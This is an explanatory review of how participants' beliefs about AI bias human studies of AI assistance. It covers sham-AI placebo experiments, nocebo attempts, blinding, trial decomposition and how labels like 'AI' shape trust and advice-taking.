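# Expectation and placebo effects in human studies of AI assistance and influence

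## What are expectation and placebo effects in a study of AI?

An expectation effect, or expectancy effect, is a change in an outcome caused by what a participant believes will happen rather than by what the system under study does. The effect is common in human studies of AI because participants usually know or guess that they are dealing with an AI and have ideas about what AI can do. Those ideas can change how hard people work, how well they think they did and how readily they take advice. When a group with an AI outperforms a group without one, participants' beliefs about AI may explain part of the gap.

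In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) led some participants to believe they had AI assistance when they had none. All the participants, who were recruited online, read that they were evaluating an intelligent assistant and then attempted the same 20 word puzzles, rearranging scrambled letters into English words. One group was told that nothing would adjust the difficulty, another that the system would make the puzzles easier after errors and harder after correct answers, and a third that an AI would choose puzzles based on their heart rate and facial expressions, tracked through the webcam. People in the error-based group expected to do better than people in the group told to expect no adjustment, and they still rated their own performance higher afterward. They had solved 71.1 percent of the puzzles, compared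 with 70.6 percent in the no-adjustment group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Placebo and nocebo effects

The assistant in that experiment was a sham AI, a system that does nothing but that researchers describe to participants as a working AI. The placebo effect of AI is an expectation effect in which people perform better, or rate their performance more highly, because they believe an AI is helping them when none is. Researchers measure it by comparing people given a sham with people given no system. In the puzzle experiment, these groups differed in their self-ratings but not in the number of puzzles they solved, so anyone who reports a placebo effect has to specify the outcome.

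Raising people's expectations does not by itself count as an expectation or placebo effect. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used the same ordinary office mouse under three descriptions, two of which presented it as an AI mouse. They rated their expected performance at 3.61 out of 7 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for either supposed AI mouse, but these higher expectations had no measurable effect on their speed or accuracy.

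Medicine also distinguishes the placebo response from the placebo effect. *The Placebo Effect in Medicine and Clinical Practice* defines the placebo *response* as all the improvement in a placebo group, including recovery that would have happened anyway and regression to the mean (the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to average the next time). The placebo *effect* is only the part that the placebo causes. The same distinction applies in studies of AI, where people can improve through practice alone. One of the students with the mouse wondered whether the apparent help was just a matter of being "more practised". If a sham group improves from its first session to its second, researchers therefore need to compare it with people who had the same practice and no sham to tell how much of the improvement the sham caused.

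In a nocebo effect, by contrast, a negative belief makes performance or evaluation worse. Kosch and colleagues suggest testing for one by telling people that an AI is picking the hardest puzzles for them. If they then do worse than people with no system, even though the puzzles are the same, the belief caused the difference. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) cites a gaming experiment in which negative expectations about the delay between a player's input and the screen reduced both performance and enjoyment. Negative expectations are hard to create with AI, since participants in the paper's own experiments expected to do better with the AI even after reading that it impaired people. A null result from such an experiment provides no evidence about nocebo effects, because participants never held the negative belief.

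### Demand, novelty and observation

Other effects can produce similar results. In a demand effect, participants guess what the researchers hope to find and change their behaviour to go along with it or resist it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people who try harder in the AI group because they think the researchers expect them to beat the others. They may do this even if they think the AI is useless. To distinguish a demand effect from an expectation effect, researchers can change the stated purpose of the study while keeping the description of the AI the same. Only a demand effect should change with the purpose. Self-ratings alone cannot distinguish the two. In the word-puzzle experiment, participants knew about all the conditions and had to say whether they would do better than the other groups, which may have encouraged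 the assisted group to rate themselves higher. Their ratings may reflect sincere belief, politeness or both.

A novelty effect is a response to the newness of a tool. People explore it, enjoy it and put in more effort for a while. The effect appears in data as a gain that shrinks with use, so a study lasting one afternoon cannot detect it. Novelty and expectation overlap because cutting-edge technology itself raises hopes of improvement, as Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024) note in *Evaluating Interactive AI*. But someone's high expectations of AI may last for years after the excitement has gone.

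The observation effect, or Hawthorne effect, is a change in people's behaviour because they know that someone is watching. It is named after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers' output in the 1920s and 1930s. If researchers watch both groups equally, both may work harder than they would at home, and the difference between them can stay the same. The comparison is less reliable when one group gets more attention, for instance when researchers record the screens of the AI group only.

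Beliefs also affect the participants who do not get the AI. Control participants who know that others have a useful tool may become discouraged and try less hard, which makes the AI look better than it is. Methodologists call this resentful demoralisation. Control participants may instead try to show that they can manage without the tool, which is called compensatory rivalry and makes the AI look worse than it is. Researchers could detect either effect by comparing the control group with a similar group that had never heard of an AI condition, but few trials include one. Researchers have expectations too, and one who is enthusiastic about AI may give the AI group a fuller introduction or mark its work more generously.

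### Why a chat assistant has no sugar pill

Medical researchers address most of these problems with blinding, which means keeping participants, staff, assessors or analysts from knowing who received which condition. *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases* (Kaptchuk, 2011) describes how physicians first used blinding against unorthodox healers. In 1784 a royal commission under Benjamin Franklin examined Anton Mesmer's "animal magnetism" in Paris. The commissioners blindfolded people and sometimes misled them about whether they were receiving magnetism. The subjects felt the effects only when they had been told to expect them, whether or not they were receiving magnetism. The commission had varied the treatment and the belief separately, which many modern trials do not do. In 1800 John Haygarth showed that wooden rods relieved rheumatism about as well as the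 metal "tractors" that healers were selling as magnetic.

Mainstream medicine was slower to use blinding to test its own remedies. Between 1911 and 1914, Adolf Bingel gave 937 diphtheria patients either antitoxin serum or plain horse serum, alternating between the two, and only he knew who got which. Blinding and random assignment became routine only in the second half of the twentieth century.

The method works for drugs because a patient cannot see what is in a capsule, and the drug acts whether or not the patient knows about it. But a chat assistant acts only through what its user types and reads. Users would notice within a message or two if a sham assistant returned nonsense, and a sham that returned useful answers would no longer be inert. Having a hidden person write the answers, as in a Wizard of Oz study, does not solve this, because the help is still real. Shams are far easier to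 build for software that supposedly works in the background, like the puzzle assistant, which is one reason so much of the placebo research on AI concerns such software.

The problem is familiar to researchers who run human uplift studies, which measure, usually through randomised trials, how access to an AI changes human performance on a task. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 of these researchers and report that blinding participants is often infeasible because the interaction with the AI is explicit, conversational and central to the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), an account of one such study, lists the lack of double-blinding as a limitation and explains that "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". Researchers can still remove differences in screen design by giving the control group a placeholder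 interface with the same layout and the AI features switched off. They can also remove graders' bias by not telling them whose work they are marking. With both measures in place, participants still know whether they have an AI.

### Splitting a trial's result into parts

A little notation makes clear what an unblinded trial measures. Let Y(s,b) be the mean outcome, for example the share of tasks that people complete. The letter s is 1 if a working system is present and 0 if it is absent; b is 1 if the person believes that an AI is helping and 0 if the person believes that there is none. This gives four possible means:

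- Y(0,0): people have no system and know it, like an ordinary control group.
- Y(0,1): people have a sham and believe that it works.
- Y(1,0): people get real help from the system but do not believe that an AI is involved, as when software adjusts a task without announcing it.
- Y(1,1): people have a working AI and know it.

An open-label trial is one in which participants know which condition they are in. It estimates Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), and that difference is always the sum of three terms:

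Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)]

The bracket with Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) is the system effect, or what the software adds for people who do not think an AI is helping them. Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) is the belief effect, or the effect of thinking an AI is helping when none is. The long bracket is the interaction, or how much more or less the system adds when people believe an AI is helping them. It is positive if this belief leads people to consult the AI more often and make better use of its answers. It is negative if they stop checking its answers for mistakes, or if belief alone already brings them close to the best possible score and leaves the system little to add.

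For a chat assistant, the interaction may well be the largest of the three. Hardly anyone asks questions of an assistant they believe isn't there, so Y(1,0) is difficult even to imagine without a cover story, such as presenting the AI's answers as a human expert's. That cover story would introduce participants' beliefs about experts.

Kosch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of experiment with shams, which estimate different parts of this sum. A placebo study compares a sham with no system to find out whether belief alone has an effect. It estimates Y(0,1) − Y(0,0). A placebo-controlled study compares a working system with a sham to find out what the system adds to belief. It estimates Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), which equals the system effect plus the interaction. This difference excludes the belief effect, but it is still measured among people who believe in the AI, and it matches the system effect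 among non-believers only if the interaction is zero. When Kosch and colleagues searched the computing literature, only four of the 27 relevant publications they found had used a placebo control.

The notation simplifies reality in two ways. First, belief comes in degrees, and researchers control only what they tell people, which may differ from what people believe. The webcam story in the word-puzzle experiment did not reliably raise expectations, even though it described the more sophisticated system. A weak difference between a sham group and a control group may therefore mean that belief has little effect, or that the description changed few beliefs. Researchers can tell which only if they also asked participants what they expected. Second, Y(0,0) may not reflect normal performance without the AI, because control participants who resent missing out or want to prove a point do not perform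 as they would on an ordinary working day.

### When the belief effect is an error

Whether the belief effect biases a result depends on the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate. Suppose a firm wants to know what will happen if it gives its staff an AI assistant. The staff will know they have it, and if confidence in the tool makes them take on harder tasks, that is part of what the firm is paying for. The right quantity is then Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), which includes the belief effect, but only if the trial's participants believe roughly what the staff will believe a year later. A trial that captures only a first-week burst of effort does not meet that condition.

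Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model is better than the old one. Participants who have read about the new model may work harder with it, which would create some of the measured advantage even if the two models were identical. The belief effect is an error here, so the comparison has to hold belief fixed, for instance by giving both models the same name and introduction.

Uplift studies on dangerous tasks fall between these cases. A novice who wanted to misuse a model would know that it was an AI, so an estimate of real-world risk should include whatever effect that knowledge has. But regulators and developers also read such studies as measurements of the model, and compare them across models and across years in which public opinion of AI has shifted. Paskov and colleagues write that the "central interpretive choice" to emerge from their interviews is whether to treat behaviour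 that comes from expectation as a confound to minimise or as an integral part of realistic AI use. They argue that a trial without blinding has weak internal validity (grounds for saying that one thing caused another) if readers take its result to isolate the model's capability, and that its external validity (the extent to which the finding carries over elsewhere) suffers when readers compare it with studies that described the AI differently or recruited different people.

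Much of the problem lies in how conclusions are worded. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a template stating that *assignment* to AI access caused a given change in a specified population, compared with a specified alternative. A well-run open-label trial can support that kind of conclusion. Claiming that the model itself raised performance by the same amount would require separate grounds for thinking that the belief effect was small.

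## Do people perform better when they believe an AI is helping them?

People who believe an AI is helping them expect to do better, and sometimes report afterward that they did, but experiments have found little or no change in their actual performance. The largest measured gain is about 1 percent, and that estimate is uncertain. In all of these experiments the AI is a sham, so any difference between working with and without it comes from what participants believe.

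The earliest work was about enjoyment. Kosch and colleagues describe experiments in which players found a game more immersive when told it was adapting to them, even though it wasn't. They also describe experiments in which fake controls for a social media feed made users feel more in control of it. Researchers began studying performance later and have tested only a handful of tasks.

### Word puzzles

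Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people for their first word-puzzle experiment and analysed the results of 255. These 255 people had 45 seconds for each of the 20 puzzles, in a session of about 15 minutes. Most of the people excluded had failed a short quiz on the instructions.

The error-based story raised expectations (p = 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand experiments). The webcam story had a weaker effect that chance could explain (p = 0.086). Only the error-based group rated its performance higher afterward.

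This result weakens the case that the placebo effect is specific to AI. Making a puzzle easier after a mistake takes only a few lines of ordinary code, but participants' expectations rose more when they were told the system did this than when they were told the webcam story, which featured a neural network. Kosch and colleagues count both systems as AI, but participants may simply have liked the promise of easier puzzles when they got stuck.

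Neither story improved scores. The webcam group solved 67.6 percent of the puzzles, three percentage points fewer than the no-adjustment group, and chance could explain that gap too. But the experiment was too imprecise to detect a small effect. For the error-based story, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about four points worse to five points better. Participants also did not notice that the system did nothing. The error-based group rated how well the puzzles had adapted at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.5 in the no-adjustment group.

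Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected to do better solved more puzzles (r = 0.25), and that this correlation was stronger in the webcam group (0.40) than in the no-adjustment group (0.12). But the researchers randomized only the descriptions people received, not their expectations. People who are good at anagrams probably know it, so they would expect higher scores and get them even if the expectation had no effect. A real difference between the groups might favour a causal reading, because skill alone should produce about the same correlation in every group. But a standard test of the difference between 0.40 and 0.12 gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the groups may not really differ.

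In a second experiment, each participant solved 40 five-letter puzzles with the webcam system supposedly on and 40 with no system, in an order that varied from person to person. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. Participants found the cover story more convincing when they could compare the two conditions directly. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the system and 21.1 without it, and they rated their performance higher with it both before and after the task. They solved 61.2 percent with the system and 60.8 percent without it, a difference of about a sixth of a puzzle, compared with the difference of about three puzzles they had expected.

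The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of 2.8 percentage points. Individual scores varied between the two conditions much more than they had assumed, and the published test statistic implies an interval for the effect from about five points worse to six points better. This interval still rules out the gain of about eight points that participants expected.

Here too, people who expected a bigger advantage from the system tended to do relatively better with it (r = 0.28). General skill cannot explain this, because each person is compared with themselves. But participants estimated their score just before each set of puzzles, so someone who was improving or getting tired could have noticed during the first set and adjusted their second estimate. Kosch and colleagues report gains only in participants who expected them. Since the average did not change, other participants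 must have done worse with the system, which a general boost from belief would not explain.

### Risk-taking with a fake brain interface

Belief in an AI might change people's decisions even if it doesn't change their abilities. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) put electrode caps on 30 people and told them that an AI would read their brain activity and play inaudible sounds to sharpen their visual processing. The system played no sounds. Participants then played a card game, once with the system supposedly on and once with it supposedly off.

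In each round, participants turned over cards one at a time and could stop whenever they liked. Most cards won them 10 or 30 points, but one or three cards in the deck lost them 250 or 750. Psychologists use the number of cards turned over to measure risk-taking. To make better vision seem useful, the researchers showed the cards face up for a second and then shuffled them too fast for anyone to follow. The researchers also fixed the outcomes in advance, so the experiment could measure willingness to take risks but not performance.

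After the debriefing, 14 of the 27 people in the analysis said they had fully believed in the system, 11 reported minor suspicions, one said they had not believed in it, and one did not answer. Before playing, the participants expected to score 480 points with the system and 347 without it.

Villa and colleagues report that participants still believed in the improvement after the game, but the evidence is weak because none of the ratings after the game was clearly above the midpoint of the scale. The scale ran from 1 to 7, so its midpoint was 4, but the researchers tested whether the averages were above 3. Agreement that the system had improved performance averaged 4.11, and agreement that it had made the task easier averaged 3.74.

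The sham had no clear effect on risk-taking either. Participants typically turned over 18 or 19 cards per round, and the researchers estimate that they turned over 0.8 more with the system on, with an interval from 0.4 fewer to 2.0 more. Participants who expected a larger gain took more risks with the system on, but this does not establish the researchers' conclusion that expecting an improvement is necessary for the extra risk-taking. As with the puzzles, the study did not assign expectations at random, and people who are optimistic about new technology may also take more risks when they think it is switched on. Adding expectations to the researchers' model did not improve its fit to the data.

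The cap did record brain activity, and the researchers examined two signals. One showed no effect of the sham. The other was the P300, a response that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds after a noteworthy event. It was slightly weaker when people thought the system was on.

### Faster responses to flashed letters

Kloft and colleagues reported the only gain in measured performance among these experiments. They told 66 people in a laboratory that a system would read their stress levels through electrodes on two fingers and adjust the pace of a task to suit them. On each trial, a letter appeared for 50 milliseconds before a scribble covered it, and the participant pressed a key to choose which of two letters it had been. Everyone did 200 trials with the system supposedly active and 200 with it supposedly inactive, but the pace was random in both cases.

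The researchers analysed the responses of 58 people. With the sham active, participants took an average of 604 milliseconds and got 90.07 percent of the letters right. With it inactive, they took 611 milliseconds and got 89.35 percent right. Practice had a larger effect on speed, as response times fell from 619 milliseconds in the first half of the experiment to 596 in the second. Aalto University's news article about the experiment, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, might lead readers to expect a larger effect than seven milliseconds and seven extra correct answers per thousand.

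Even this difference may be due to chance. Kloft and colleagues fitted statistical models to about 22,500 individual responses. The models allowed some people to be faster than others overall, but assumed that the sham changed everyone's speed by the same amount. If the change varied between people, the models overstate how certain the result is. The researchers also report the difference as 0.12 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the change varied between people. With 58 people, that gives a t-statistic of about 0.9, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The practice effect, at 0.39 standard deviations, gives a t-statistic well above that threshold.

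If the difference is real, something other than the belief that an AI was helping could have caused it. Only the instructions for the active condition said that the AI would monitor participants' behaviour and physiological signals. Participants may have responded a little faster because they thought the AI was watching them, which would be an observation effect.

The manipulation check does not establish whether belief in the AI caused the change in speed. Of the 64 people who answered the question after the debriefing, 27 said they had fully believed that an AI was adapting the task, 27 said they had had some suspicion and 10 said they had not believed it. The change in speed did not depend on their answers. Kloft and colleagues take this to mean that the effect holds whatever people say they believed, but it could also mean that belief in the AI was not the cause. The answers may also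 be inaccurate, because people who have just learned that a system was fake may misremember how convinced they were.

### The drift-diffusion analysis

To find out how the sham might have improved performance, Kloft and colleagues used the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to study quick choices between two options. In this model, a person collects noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, and each boundary stands for one of the answers. Three quantities determine how fast and how accurate the person is:

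- The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up in favour of the correct answer.
- The boundary separation, α, is the amount of evidence the person requires before answering.
- The non-decision time, τ, is the time that everything else takes, such as seeing the letter and pressing the key.

If the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, then:

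P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αv))

Mean response time = τ + (α / 2v) × tanh(αv / 2)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as the number in the brackets grows. A higher drift rate makes people faster and more accurate, while a wider boundary separation makes them more accurate but slower. Researchers can therefore use the model to distinguish people who got better at the task from people who only became more cautious or hasty.

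With the sham AI active, people required slightly more evidence before answering (the boundary separation was about 2 percent wider), although Kloft and colleagues had predicted that they would require less and answer more hastily. The drift rate, which measures how fast people gather information, was about 6 percent higher, and the non-decision time was about 4 percent shorter. The researchers concluded that believing in the AI made people gather information faster, possibly because they felt more confident.

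Putting these estimates into the formulas, however, suggests that most of the speed-up came from perceiving the letter and pressing the key faster, or from being more alert, and less of it from thinking faster. The higher drift rate shortens the decision and the wider boundaries lengthen it, for a net saving of only about 5 milliseconds. The shorter non-decision time saves about 12. Because the published estimates are rounded, these figures are approximate and add up to more than the observed 7 milliseconds.

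Non-decision time is also the least trustworthy of the three quantities because, as Kloft and colleagues note, it is sensitive to contaminated data. They had planned to discard responses faster than 300 milliseconds but lowered the limit to 150 because participants were quicker than expected. The typical non-decision time in the model is about 300 milliseconds, so some of the fastest responses they kept may have been guesses. The analysis also repeats the assumption that the sham affected everyone equally, so its estimates, though they look precise, should be treated with the same caution as the difference in average speed.

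### Why a bad description did not lower expectations

Kloft and colleagues also hoped to produce a nocebo effect. About half of their participants read that the system had made its first users perform worse and feel more stressed, and that it was unreliable and risky. The others read that it had improved performance and reduced stress, and that it was reliable and safe.

Participants in both groups favoured the AI. On average, they estimated their score at 142 letters out of 200 with the system active and 130 with it inactive. The group given the negative description rated the system's overall benefit a little under half a point lower out of seven, but the sample was too small to distinguish this difference from zero. The comparison between descriptions is also weaker than the one between active and inactive, because the researchers tested nearly everyone in the negative group before starting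 on the positive group, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description. Of these, 46 had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and the other 44 could continue whatever they answered. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, but those who had to answer correctly were less hopeful, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1. The gap was wider when participants predicted their scores out of 200. Those who could continue regardless expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI. Those who had to answer correctly expected about three more, which chance could explain.

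Some of the optimism therefore came from people who had skimmed the instructions. The rest seems to have come from participants' existing beliefs about AI. When they explained their predictions, they most often described AI as a helper. One reasoned that "AI models enhance our performances" and that this one would too. Very few expected the AI to get in their way, even though they had just read that it did.

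Kloft and colleagues argue against a demand effect because participants sped up even after reading that the system would make them worse, which they would hardly have done to please the researchers. This is a good argument that they weren't trying to please, but participants can also resist what they think the researchers expect. Someone who hears that an AI will make a task harder may concentrate more to compensate.

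Negative suggestions can work when the sham is not an AI. In *Beyond expectations*, older adults heard an inert sound, and telling some of them that it would harm their attention affected their performance. The study differs from the letter experiment in age group, task and setting, so the comparison is loose. Still, AI's good reputation may partly explain why it is hard to produce a nocebo effect with a sham AI.

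### An ordinary mouse with an AI label

Von Felten and colleagues had 28 students click back and forth between two targets of varying width and distance, a task researchers have used for decades to compare input devices. Each student clicked 225 times under each description of the mouse. In one description, the researchers said that machine learning was smoothing and speeding up the cursor. In another, they said that an AI was also using signals from a sensor under the student's left hand. They staged a small connection error to make the set-up look real, and no student suspected a deception, even when the interviewer asked directly.

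Fitts's law says that people take longer to hit targets that are smaller or farther away. The difficulty of a movement, in bits, is log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Throughput, a combined measure of speed and accuracy, is the difficulty divided by the time taken. Von Felten and colleagues corrected it for where the clicks landed. Participants' expected performance had risen by about two points on the seven-point scale, but their throughput was similar with all three devices, at 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse, 5.57 with the machine-learning mouse and 5.60 with the sensor. Error rates were between 8 and 9 percent with each device.

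The students did not favour the AI in their questionnaires either. They reported about the same workload with every mouse, and they rated the version with the sensor about ten points less usable than the plain mouse on a 100-point scale, although that difference could be due to chance. But in interviews, many of them described the machine-learning mouse as smoother, faster or more intuitive. Researchers may therefore find that a sham feature improves people's experience when they invite participants to talk about it, but not when they use a standard questionnaire.

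The sample gave von Felten and colleagues an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (f = 0.25). If both labels worked equally well, such an effect would be a difference of about half a standard deviation, or roughly a 7 percent gain in throughput. The results were more precise than planned because each student's throughput hardly changed between conditions, but they do not rule out a gain of about 3 percent. Kloft and colleagues reported a difference in response times of about 1 percent. This experiment would have missed an effect that small, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

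### Sham assistants for writing and reasoning

All of these shams supposedly worked in the background, while most people now encounter AI as an assistant that answers them in words. No published experiment seems to have given people a sham language-model assistant and measured how well they wrote, reasoned or came up with ideas. The nearest work concerns people's satisfaction, not the quality of their own work. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) sets out to test whether a language model's advertised performance affects users' opinions of it, and predicts that people who choose a model with lower advertised performance will be less satisfied. Von Felten and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on game dialogue in which players rated the story more highly when they believed a human had written it.

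Research on other kinds of sham covers a wider range of mental tasks. Schwarz and Büchel (2015), in *Cognition and the Placebo Effect*, note that expectations readily change how people perceive their condition, but affect objective measures only in some domains. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* reviews studies with similarly mixed results. In one, people who believed that a tone would help or harm their thinking felt a strong effect, but their performance didn't change. In another, students scored higher on a knowledge test when they thought they were seeing the answers subliminally. In a third, people who expected an hour of memory training to make them more intelligent scored higher on an intelligence test afterward than people who did the training without that expectation.

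Studies like the last two suggest that belief can matter more on tests where people have to search their memory or keep working at a problem. But there are few such studies, and some of the others found no effect.

Expectations may also be stronger when experience supports them. In *Evidence for Cognitive Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Healthy Individuals*, Turi, Bjørkedal and colleagues (2018) gave 80 people sham brain stimulation and tested how they learned from rewards. The researchers combined a description with conditioning, which means giving people experiences that seem to confirm what they have heard. Positive suggestions raised both expected and perceived performance, negative suggestions lowered both, and the two groups differed in how they learned from gains and losses. The sham-AI experiments relied mainly on a description and convincing equipment. A person who has used a working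 assistant every day for a year has had far more conditioning than any of the participants in those experiments, and may respond more strongly as a result.

### From seconds to hours

Participants expected much larger gains than they achieved in every experiment that measured both. In the second puzzle experiment, people expected to solve 16 percent more puzzles with the sham AI and solved less than 1 percent more. In the letter task, they expected to get about 10 percent more letters right and got less than 1 percent more. If each participant counts as one observation, none of the measured gains clearly differs from zero. Believing that an AI is helping therefore seems to improve performance very little on anagrams, letter recognition or mouse control, although effects of a few percent remain possible for all three.

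Effects on longer tasks could be quite different. Someone who sees a letter for 50 milliseconds cannot look at it for longer by trying harder, and most students are already about as good with a mouse as they will ever be. A person who spends an afternoon writing a report or a program has many more decisions to make, such as how ambitious to be, how long to stay with a difficult problem and whether to check the result. Confidence in an AI could affect all of these decisions in either direction, since people who feel well supported may persist for longer or relax and do less.

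Longer tasks also give people time to change their minds. In the letter task, participants initially rated their expected speed with the AI at 62 on a scale where 50 meant no difference. After about 17 minutes of trials, they rated how fast they had been at 55. Over a full working day, most people who believed in a sham AI would probably stop believing in it. An assistant that did useful work would keep reinforcing the belief, so the effect might last.

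Finally, the sham experiments cannot measure how belief changes people's use of a real assistant, because their systems gave participants nothing to consult. Over several hours, changes in use could easily matter more than any change in effort or alertness.

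## Does the description of a system change how far people trust it and follow its advice?

The description of a system affects what people say about it more than whether they follow its advice. People rate the same chatbot or the same medical answer quite differently depending on what they have read about its source. The few experiments that also recorded behaviour found that the word "AI" itself had little or no effect on it. Descriptions did change behaviour when they included information about how good the advice was likely to be.

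In most of the experiments below, unlike the sham experiments, people get a working chatbot or real advice. Researchers keep it the same for everyone but change how they describe it, so any difference in responses beyond chance comes from the description.

### Stated trust and reliance

Stated trust is how trustworthy, competent or reliable people say a system is. Reliance is what they do with its output, such as whether they take its advice and how far they change their own judgment. Reliance can also depend on how confident people are in their own answer, so they may ignore an adviser they rate highly or follow one they distrust.

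To measure reliance on numerical advice, researchers ask a person for a first estimate, show them the advice and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Imperfections of Machine Learning* (Leffrang, 2025) gives an example in which a person first estimates 40, receives advice of 50 and settles on 42. The weight on the advice is (42 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 0.2, so the person moved a fifth of the way toward it. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. If the advice and the person's own estimate are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a weight of 0.5 is best on average.

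The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can become very large when the two are close, so Leffrang caps it at 1. Leffrang ignores the direction of the change, so someone who moves from 40 to 38 after advice of 50 scores 0.2, the same as someone who moves to 42. People may also revise an estimate simply because they have had longer to think. These problems matter less when researchers give two groups identical advice under different labels and compare the average weights.

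That comparison measures a label effect, which is the change in people's responses when researchers attribute the same content to an AI rather than to a human or no named source.

### Telling people what a chatbot wants

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, one group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their wellbeing, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. About half talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the others to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

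According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 percent of the people who read that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79 percent of those who read that it had no motives. Only 44 percent of those who read that it was malicious believed it.

Among people who used GPT-3, agreement that the chatbot was trustworthy averaged 5.13 out of 7 when it was described as caring, 4.59 when it was described as having no motives and 3.81 when it was described as malicious. The caring and malicious groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for an introduction of a sentence or two. On other questions, the caring description raised ratings more than the malicious one lowered them. For example, the caring group rated the effectiveness of the chatbot's mental health advice at 4.52, while the other two groups rated it at 3.65 and 3.58. Kloft and colleagues also found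 it hard to lower people's expectations of a sham AI.

The descriptions had no such effect for ELIZA. Its trust ratings were about 2 out of 7 in all three groups. Nearly everyone agreed that it often made no sense, and its faults were apparently too obvious for a favorable description to increase trust.

The ratings may partly be a demand effect. Someone who has just read that a chatbot cares about them can repeat that description when asked whether it is empathetic. Conversation length, the one simple measure of behaviour, was about the same in all three groups (p = 0.73).

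MIT News also describes a feedback loop, in which people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly and so received warmer replies. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on trust. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues tracked the tone of the conversations, they grouped people by the motive they perceived in the chatbot rather than by the description they had read. People reported this motive after the conversation, so someone whose conversation went badly could have decided for that reason that the chatbot was manipulative. In the GPT-3 conversations, messages from people who perceived a manipulative chatbot became more negative over time, but messages from people who perceived a caring one did not become more positive.

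### "AI", "algorithm" or "computer program"

Researchers often choose between terms like "computer program", "algorithm" and "AI" without much thought. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the choice matters. In their first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, with no further information, and rated what it stood for on scales from 1 to 5.

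In one experiment, the average competence score was 4.23 for "computer", 4.10 for "computer program", 4.01 for "artificial intelligence", 3.74 for "algorithm" and 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model". Von Felten and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that "AI" sounds more competent than "computer", but these averages show the opposite. "AI" did sound more complex and more like a person than "computer" did.

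The participants also compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. In these comparisons, no other term produced clearly different answers from "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues suggest that when people compare a machine with a human, they stop thinking about which kind of machine it is.

In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, a system assigned Chris a piece of machinery to check, based on records of past breakdowns. In the other, it evaluated Chris's performance from recordings of calls with customers. The story called the decision-maker by one of six terms for a system, or "a manager". Participants then rated how far they trusted it to make a good decision, from 1 to 7:

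| Decision-maker | Assigning work | Evaluating work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.38 | 4.61 |
| Computer program | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Robot | 5.14 | 3.04 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Automated system | 4.86 | 2.77 |
| Algorithm | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.60 | 3.67 |

Of the six terms for a system, "sophisticated statistical model" received the most trust for evaluating work and the least for assigning it, so no term was best for both tasks. The task affected trust more than the term did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it, while the largest gap between two terms within a task was 1.2 points.

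Langer and colleagues were partly repeating a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no clear difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm that assigned work. They would have confirmed that result if they had called the system only a "robot" or a "computer program", but contradicted it with any of their other four terms, including Lee's own, "algorithm". Some of this variation is probably noise, since only about 45 people read each version. The effects also depended on how the researchers asked, since the term changed answers to the single questions about trust and fairness but not scores on a seven-question scale of procedural justice. No participant had to act on the system's decisions.

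### Taking advice from an "AI"

Leffrang and Mueller (2023) tested whether labels change how much advice people take. Their title, *AI Washing*, refers to the practice of selling simple statistical software as AI. Across two online experiments, 120 people made numerical estimates, with an incentive to do well, and received advice from humans and algorithms under various labels. People took more of a human adviser's advice when the label suggested greater expertise, although the advice was the same. Labels for the algorithm changed how people described it but did not clearly change how much of its advice they took.

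The null result for algorithms is more informative because the same method detected a label's effect on behaviour when the advisers were human. Perhaps people take "expert" to imply accuracy but don't expect an "AI" to be more accurate than a "statistical model". But with only 120 people, the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

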